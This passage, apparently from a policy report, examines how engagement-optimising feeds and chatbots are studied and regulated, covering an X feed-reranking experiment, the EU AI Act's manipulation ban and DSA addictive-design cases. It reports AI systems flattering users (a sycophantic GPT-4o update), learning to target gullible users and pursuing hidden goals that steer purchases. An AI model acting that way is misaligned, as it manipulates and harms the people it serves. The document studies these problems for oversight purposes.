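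The records also lack a comparison group, so they can't show whether a chatbot caused a change in the person using it.

### Reordering a live feed

Researchers can compare versions of a feed without the platform's help by changing what people see in their own browsers. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepts the "For You" feed on X and sends the posts to the researchers' server, which returns them in a new order. This process adds about three seconds when the feed first opens.

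A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. At the start, hostile posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw.

The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, choosing people whose feeds were at least 5% political. For three days everyone kept their normal feed. For the next seven, one experiment moved hostile posts further down the feed, while another added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group, and 727 people completed the first and 529 the second. The table gives the differences from the control groups, with feelings measured on scales from 0 to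 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

*Science* published the experiment in 2025, and Northeastern University reports the same shift of about two points in each direction.

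All the differences in feelings were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first change in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The result is more convincing because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have adjusted their answers to please the researchers. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment, which suggests they were short-lived.

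The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. This is only weak evidence that a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing engagement. The repost rate was 0.46% in the group shown fewer hostile posts, compared with 0.74% in its control group. In the group shown more hostile posts, it was 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in its control group. These differences could be due to chance in a study of this size, but they would matter to a platform if they were real.

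The experiment doesn't show that X's own ranking favours hostility. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues' audit is better evidence on that question because it compared X's ranking with a chronological feed.

A browser extension can only rearrange posts that the platform supplies. To add hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. They also had to ask people to use X only in a web browser, because the extension doesn't work in the phone app. They could not retrain X's ranking system on a different objective, which would be the best way to show the effects of rewarding engagement.

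### Inside the company

An investigator with internal access could read the weights in a ranking formula and see which version won each A/B test. Outsiders rarely see these tests, which can cover millions of people and include the versions the company rejected. The public learned from employees who spoke to reporters that HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, had won OpenAI's test.

Internal records have limits too. If a company never asked its users about loneliness, its A/B tests can't reveal an effect on loneliness. A training objective shows what the company rewarded, but not how the system learned to earn that reward. Williams and colleagues' chatbots targeted gullible users although the training objective included nothing about gullibility. Investigators also need complete records. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that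 Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit by most American states, which had accused it of concealing internal research on harms to children.

The European Union (EU) gives some researchers a legal route to this information. Its *Digital Services Act* (DSA) applies its strictest rules to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from these platforms to study risks to society. The detailed rules list A/B test results among the data they can request. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

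The DSA also gives researchers access to data that are already public. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this access, according to Economx's *Veszélyben a TikTok Európában*. It had also made preliminary findings about TikTok's data access in October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

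The EU's *AI Act* has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
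- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" matter for optimisers because a system can distort behaviour without anyone having chosen that aim. The word "purposefully" gives companies a possible defence, since a chatbot that learned to flatter through trial and error arguably doesn't do so purposefully. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban can still cover a system that learns manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example because human raters favoured them during training. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts could read "purposefully" more narrowly.

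It may be hard to prove that people would otherwise have decided differently. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment on purchases, the chatbot's hidden goal accounted for more than half of the harmful choices, but nobody could tell from a single conversation whether the goal had caused that person's choice. The ban also covers effects on groups, so a randomised trial could be important evidence. Regulators would need to run one or get one from the company.

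Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if the objective or effect is to distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. This could cover a chatbot that uses a customer's poverty to sell them something harmful. Loneliness or a recent bereavement fits the wording less clearly. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

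### Thresholds for powerful models

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ basic calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

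The code requires signatories to always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. They must normally bring in independent evaluators before release, with exceptions such as a model no riskier than one already shown to be safe. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. This definition suits an AI system used to sway an election, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot that learns to encourage a few gamblers, who are neither a large population nor powerful.

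Companies also set their own thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which King describes as exploratory. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, possibly causing severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues' studies support this assessment, and Google DeepMind has published the materials so that others can repeat them. The company plans to extend the work to sound, images, video and models that act on a user's behalf. Because the threshold concerns misuse, it is less suited to manipulation that a model learns from users' approval.

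Under its original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It would release a model only if the model scored "medium" or lower on each risk after safeguards. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list. The revised framework focused on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

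OpenAI's reasoning is defensible if the framework is only for catastrophes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI changed political opinions by several points, and that much of the change faded. But Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* the decision was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Investigations of misuse also begin only once people are using a model, whereas a capability threshold can delay its release.

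OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o nine days after announcing the change. Keeping the old category would probably not have stopped the release, because OpenAI's persuasion tests measured how well a model could change minds when asked to, while the update tended to flatter people who had not asked for it.

### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

In *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, Isola (2026) notes that "addictive design" has no precise definition, and describes it as a combination of interface features, user data and algorithms meant to keep people on a service as long as possible. Infinite scroll removes stopping points, notifications bring people back, and a recommender supplies rewards at unpredictable intervals, like a slot machine.

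Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' physical and mental well-being, including risks from their recommender systems. The Act doesn't mention addictive design. Every year the platforms must also pay for an independent audit of their compliance.

The Commission has used these duties to remove one feature. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks first. TikTok suspended the rewards, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

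The larger cases are still open. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long children spend on it at night (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services*, 2026). On 10 July it reached similar conclusions about Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The changes it wants include turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta disputes the findings and says its accounts for teenagers let parents limit use to 15 minutes a day. The Commission also opened a case against the shopping platform Shein in February, partly over points that reward users for activity.

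On 6 November the European Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes", in which repeated videos about sadness or body image may harm vulnerable people (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services*). According to Dawn.fi's *EU* (2026), the Commission found that lingering on a video could override a user's choice of "Not interested". An outsider could check this with pairs of test accounts by pressing the button on both, then lingering on videos with only one. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using watch time to steer recommendations, rely more on users' explicit choices and test its algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings fundamentally inaccurate.

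According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the DSA by early December 2026 and had fined Temu, AliExpress and X. The addictive-design cases against TikTok and Meta had not led to fines. If the Commission confirms its preliminary findings in those cases, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the cases may fail in court. A company must be able to tell in advance what the law requires, and a duty to reduce risks does not clearly include a duty to turn off autoplay. The Commission could have published guidelines on addictive design first, as it did on protecting children. The article also notes that X's fine came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, decisions would come around July 2027 in TikTok's first case and December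 2027 in Meta's, with appeals to follow.

According to the article, the Commission is expected to use its findings to negotiate changes, and a case involving Meta shows how this can work. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta agreed to reduce the number of clicks needed to report illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two. The Commission made that commitment binding on 30 November 2026, 13 months after its preliminary findings. A negotiated redesign could help users sooner than a fine, but it would leave open what the law requires of other platforms.

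The term "addictive design" now appears in the operative text of two EU proposals, the Kids Act and the Digital Fairness Act (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act would treat continuing to use a service as a consumer decision, so consumer law could apply to designs that keep people scrolling. The act would also recognise that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which may cover more people than the AI Act's list of vulnerabilities.

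Under the proposal, adults could switch addictive features off. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, some members of the European Parliament want them off by default because the features weaken the self-control a user needs to find and use the switch. The Parliament and member states have not yet agreed to either proposal.

### Duties before and after release

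| EU rule | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban on manipulation, since 2 February 2025 | Sets no specific tests, but bans putting such a system on the market | Bans using such a system |
| AI Act duties for the most capable models, since 2 August 2025, with the code of practice | Evaluate the model and report to the EU's AI Office | Monitor the model, give outside evaluators access and report serious incidents |
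| DSA duties for very large platforms, since August 2023 for the first group | Assess risks before adding a feature likely to have a critical impact on them | Assess risks and undergo an audit every year, and give researchers data |

The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the duties on capable models since 2 August 2026.

None of these rules requires a randomised trial of a chatbot's effect on its users' well-being. The code lists studies with people among the methods a developer can use, but lets the developer choose. Under the DSA, a platform first judges for itself whether a new feature is likely to have a critical impact. It could easily conclude that a small change to its ranking weights is unlikely to have one, even if the change gives more weight to replies written in anger.

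Dittmer argues that the DSA leaves regulators trying to prove that a platform has broken vague rules. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. That would give companies a reason to run better tests before release. Such standards would work best for known features such as autoplay, because regulators can't write a standard for a tactic that an optimiser hasn't found yet. For those tactics, regulators would need to set limits on harm and require companies to measure it.
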